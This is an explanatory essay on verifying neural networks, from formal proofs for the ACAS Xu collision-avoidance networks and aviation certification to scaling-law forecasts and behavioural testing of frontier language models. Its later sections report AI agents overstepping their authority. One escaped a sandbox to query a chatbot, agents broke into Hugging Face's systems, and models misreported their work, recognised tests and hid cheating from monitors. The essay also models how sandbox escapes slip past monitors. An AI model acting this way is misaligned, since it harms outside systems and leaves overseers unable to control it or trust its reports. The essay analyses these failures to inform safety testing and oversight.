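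Transformers are also hard to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear function. The competition's two transformers for classifying photographs have only about 70,000 weights each. Their designers reduced them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For larger networks, some tools offer a probabilistic guarantee based on samples instead of a proof.

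### When rounding undoes a proof

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. Near 100 million, the standard 32-bit format can represent only every eighth whole number. Suppose a unit calculates max(0, x + 100,000,000) and the next layer subtracts 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic the result for x = 1 is 1, so a verifier can prove that the output is at least 0.5. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000 and returns 0, so the proof, though correct for exact arithmetic, does not hold for the network as it runs.

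Trained networks rarely contain numbers like these, though someone could put them there deliberately. Smaller rounding errors are harder to avoid. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

The verifier's arithmetic can also go wrong. Exact fractions were too slow for Reluplex, which performs millions of operations on a large network, so Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded a millionth. They acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them.

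Allowing a small tolerance doesn't solve the problem. If a network's maximum output is 0.9999999, the property "the output stays below 1" is true. A judge who allows an error of a millionth would still accept that output as a counterexample, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both be right. Since 2026 a counterexample has had to satisfy the input conditions exactly. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the judges don't count the result against another tool's proof.

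Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The competition therefore includes networks with hidden counterexamples, and any tool that reports a proof for one of them must be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would be especially useful for a verifier written by an AI tool.

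### What cannot be written as a formula

The requirement "If the intruder is directly ahead, do not advise clear of conflict" is easy to write down because distance and direction are inputs to the network. A network that must recognise pedestrians takes brightness values as inputs, and nobody can write a formula for which combinations of them show a pedestrian. Such a formula would itself be a pedestrian detector, so engineers would not need the network. A faster verifier can't help, because it would still need a formula to check the network against.

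Researchers prove something weaker instead. For image classifiers, they usually prove that the label stays the same when no brightness value changes by more than a small amount, such as 1/255. This rules out one kind of adversarial example around one photograph. It doesn't cover a pedestrian in fog or one carrying a large box. The property can also hold when the original label is wrong.

Some of the competition's tasks try to model more realistic changes. One uses a second network to generate pictures of a vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier checks that the estimated distance is right for every picture the generator can produce within a certain range. The proof's relevance then depends on whether those pictures look like real roads. Another task concerns a network that detects whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. Its designers generated many rewordings of each question,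 converted each one to a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside the box.

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post by the AI safety institute MIRI, quotes John Fox's more general 1993 warning that formal methods are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards that will arise in use. The ACAS Xu properties illustrate this even though their inputs are simple. Ten properties cover only a small part of what the system should do, and one was wrong.

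They also describe the network's advice, not what happens to the aircraft. Proving that two aircraft will not collide also requires a model of how they move, just as the stability proofs for fuzzy controllers required a model of the machine. Sasaki and colleagues report on a separate competition in 2026 for systems in which a network controls something that moves and responds.

ACAS Xu does have an obvious complete specification, which is that the networks should always agree with the lookup tables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed in 92–99% of the states where no turn was needed, but in only 57–70% of the states where one was.

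These figures probably make the networks look worse than they are. Boniol and colleagues' tables contain about 449 million states, compared with 120 million in the table Julian and colleagues described, so the networks may have learned from a different version. A weak right turn instead of a strong one also counts as a disagreement, though it may be harmless. But the results show that a network can satisfy most of the ten properties and still often differ from the system it is supposed to copy.

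Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the tables exactly instead, using binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of the state, and the answers lead to the advice. It saves space by storing identical groups of questions only once. Each state has 30 digits, so checking one advisory takes at most 30 questions. Putting the questions in a better order reduced one diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638. The diagrams match the tables in every state, and a program can check their properties directly.

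However, the diagrams store only the best advisory, while the networks also reproduce the scores. ACAS Xu uses those scores to average over several possible positions when its sensors are uncertain, and to combine the advice for several intruders. The diagrams therefore cannot yet fully replace the table, even though they copy its advisories exactly.

### Certifying a learned component

Aviation authorities approve conventional software largely by tracing requirements. Engineers show that some part of the code implements each requirement and that every part of the code serves a requirement. They can't do this for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "turn right if the intruder approaches from the left".

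The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance. Under its March 2024 guidance, developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the trained network generalises and remains stable under small changes. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not those that act without human oversight. It assumes that the network stops learning before it enters service.

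Formal verification can supply part of this evidence. EASA worked with Collins Aerospace to study its use and published a report in 2023. Collins has contributed a task to VNN-COMP, based on networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some of the properties to be checked limit how much the estimate may change when sensor readings are off by 5–40%. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction as the readings change, or to stay within an expected range under given conditions. An engineer can write all of these as formulas, and checking them would catch some serious faults, but it wouldn't establish that the estimate is accurate.

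The 2024 guidance is not binding. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. The standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have also been working on a joint standard, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, for developing and approving aviation products that use machine learning. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal.

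## Frontier language models: a predictable loss and behaviour that must be tested

A verifier can search a collision-avoidance network for dangerous advice because engineers can specify what counts as dangerous. Nobody can specify everything a large language model should do, and today's verifiers are far from able to handle the largest models anyway. But before developers train such a model, they can forecast a single number that measures how well it will predict text.

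A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. This model's perplexity would be 2, the same as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

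### A curve fitted to small runs

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use more weights, data or computing. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022, and it takes its name from their model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Developers estimate the other five numbers by training small models and fitting the curve to their losses. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because no model could predict every word people write.

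If N and D grow in step, the loss depends roughly on the total amount of computing, C, and the formula shortens to L = E + A/C^b. Here is an extrapolation from three small runs, with invented losses:

| Computing | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 3.70 | 3.10 | 2.68 | | | | |
| Forecast loss | | | | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.04 | 1.94 |

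The first tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 0.60 and the second lowers it by 0.42, which is 0.7 times as much. If the formula holds, every later drop is also 0.7 times the one before. A model with 10,000 times the computing of the largest small run should therefore have a loss of about 1.94, compared with the floor of 1.70.

The forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the third measurement had been 2.69 instead of 2.68, the same method would give a forecast of 2.00 and a floor of 1.81. Developers reduce this sensitivity by training more than three small models, and methods like μP help keep badly chosen learning rates from distorting the curve.

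OpenAI described a forecast of this kind in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Shortly after the training run began, its researchers fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve closely predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

Nobody had derived that curve from a theory of how networks learn. Simon and colleagues intend their "learning mechanics" to become such a theory. They group scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases, which also began as patterns in measurements. The forecast has no proved margin of error, and it applies only while the training method stays the same.

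### Skills that appear suddenly

People use language models to write programs or answer questions, but they can't tell from the loss how well a model will do either task. In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. The accuracy per token may have risen smoothly while the test score stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

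This makes emergence less mysterious, but someone who needs a correct ten-digit phone number still sees a jump in performance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small models can tell us about large ones, reports that better metrics remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. It cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls and then recovers as models grow.

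GPT-4 showed such a recovery on a test that asked whether a bet had been wise. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 is a bad one, even if it happens to win. Among earlier models, larger ones were more likely to judge the bet by its result, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected GPT-4 to do worse. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They found that −ln(accuracy) follows a simple power law in training compute on several popular tests, provided the ratio of training tokens to weights stays fixed. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln(accuracy), accuracy would rise from 50% to 71% after one increase and to 84% after two. They checked the law on models with up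 to 17 billion weights. Predicting accuracy directly also worked better than predicting the loss and converting it to accuracy, which compounds the errors of both steps.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts a language model's accuracy with a trained neural network instead of a formula. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The network needs a record of the model's accuracy so far, so it can forecast only skills that somebody is already measuring. Its forecasts also come without an explanation that a person could check.

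### What OpenAI's losses show

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of the company's models. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's code, GPT-4 had 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. The first model to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

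He writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but adds that "I don't know what those capabilities will be". A developer with a good scaling law may therefore know roughly how much computing the next new ability will require without knowing what that ability will be.

*Small-Scale Experiments* supports part of this with evidence that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when those are hard to predict. But this can't hold for finished products, because training continues after a model has learned to predict text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's losses hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. By this measure, nearly all the progress in that time came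 from this later training and from models that write out their reasoning before answering. Pachocki accepts that such reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering the loss.

Comparing losses between companies is harder still, because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's data and tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic criticism from researchers at Google DeepMind, who say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

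### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A model's behaviour is even harder to predict than its abilities. After training a model to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a grading program rewards the model for completing tasks. This can change whether the model asks for permission or reports its work honestly, and no scaling law predicts these changes.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse in two ways than GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

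According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had meanwhile improved on "laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent can treat a lack of permission as another obstacle, so training it to persist may also make it overstep.

OpenAI hoped to keep the same base model and give it more reinforcement learning. The rejected version and its replacement would then have the same measured base-model loss on ordinary text, although they were supposed to behave differently.

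On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers evaluations of the model's biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities and its ability to improve AI systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. It had paused that training because a different model bypassed network restrictions on 20 September and queried a public chatbot.

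### What a clean test proves

Developers judge behaviour mostly by evaluations, which are sets of scored tasks, and by red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make the system misbehave. Both cover only a sample of what the system might do, however elaborate they are.

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials. The 1.5 million simulated encounters that engineers ran for ACAS Xu could at best have shown, with the same confidence, that the failure rate was below about two in a million.

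Language models handle so many requests that even a low failure rate can matter. It takes 300,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below one in 100,000, and a service that carries out 10 million tasks a day could still fail 100 times a day at that rate.

The trials also have to be independent. A developer learns much less from a thousand rewordings of one request than from a thousand different requests. A result with no failures is also weaker evidence if the developer made several attempts to get it. Suppose a company trains five versions of a model, each of which fails 1% of the time, and gives each version 300 trials. A particular version has only a 5% chance of passing them all, but the chance that at least one does is 22%. The classical bound on a network's error includes the number of candidates, M, for the same reason. The developer can address this problem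 by testing the chosen version again on new tasks.

Above all, the result covers only conditions like those in the test. This limit can matter a great deal, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, the model it did release. The test was modelled on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Insider reported in *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authority in this test, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases.

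Simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the opposite ranking. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a simulated attack on software outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. Neither test used OpenAI's normal safeguards, so they don't explain the difference. Both results can be correct because the tests covered different situations, and a customer's situation may differ from both.

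### Models that recognise tests

The 3/n rule assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use, but a model may recognise a test from signs such as an unrealistic company name or a task that is too neat. Suppose a model oversteps its authority in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.1%, and it has a 74% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test. A tester applying the rule would then conclude with 95% confidence that the real rate is below 1%, and running more trials of the same kind would make the estimate worse. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

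A model that recognises a simulation can also look more dangerous than it is. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it considered the action harmless, which would be true in a simulation. AISI acknowledged that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the results, but still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions. That seems right, since a model that breaks rules whenever it believes it is in a simulation will cause damage when it is mistaken.

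Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as their losses fall. Monitoring partly addresses this problem because it can cover a model's real work as well as tests. A second program reads the agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and flags suspicious behaviour. Monitoring the reasoning depends on it being an accurate record. If a grader penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to give automated graders access to the reasoning. Interpretability could eventually provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it doesn't yet cover most of what happens inside a large model.

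### Safety cases

Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have long combined different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

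For an agent in training, the main claim might be that it will not damage outside computers. The supporting argument could be that a sandbox, a closed computing environment, keeps it off the internet, and that a monitor will catch it if the sandbox fails. Each part needs its own evidence. Writing the argument down exposes assumptions that a list of test scores would not show. If the sandbox stops 99% of escape attempts and the monitor catches 99% of the rest, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, assuming the two fail independently. But an agent clever enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be better at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor catches only half of those escapes, one attempt in 200 succeeds.

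On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

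OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that block further training, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of the finished model. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers should review each case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

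The incident on 20 September shows why that last rule is useful. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later.

Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but doubted that following all of them would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. He wanted any attempt by a model to misbehave to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. Attempts are more common than successes, so counting them would also improve the statistics and give an earlier warning.

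In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further. It proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, as defined by perplexity and other evaluations. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Perplexity, which developers can forecast, would therefore help determine when they must produce evidence about behaviour, which they can't forecast. OpenAI's own history suggests that a model could become much more dangerous through later training while its loss stayed the same. The plan would work poorly in that case, so the other evaluations would matter a great deal.

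### The comparison with drugs

Nguyen's comparison with medicine is the best argument for the view that good testing is enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and regulators still approve drugs mainly on trial results.

The analogy works for many language model tasks. A hospital that wants to know how often a model mistranslates discharge letters can collect a few thousand real letters, have translators check the model's translations, and calculate a failure rate with a margin of error. An explanation of the model's weights would add little to that measurement.

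The comparison with drugs is weaker for the behaviour that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. A model may detect that it is being tested and act differently, which a drug can't do. A chemist also doesn't adjust the molecule after each bad result until the trial comes out well, but developers routinely use test failures to improve the next round of training, which can make the model better behaved or only better at the tests. Drugs also stay the same for decades, whereas OpenAI had planned to replace GPT-6 Astra within weeks, and evidence about one version is a poor guide to the next if behaviour can get worse between them.

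Drug regulators also collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, because some are too rare to appear in trials. Monitoring a language model in use serves the same purpose, and avoids much of the problem of artificial tests because the conditions are real. But while a patient with a side effect usually has a reason to report it, GPT-6.1 Astra's faults included giving users a false account of what it had done, which they may not notice.
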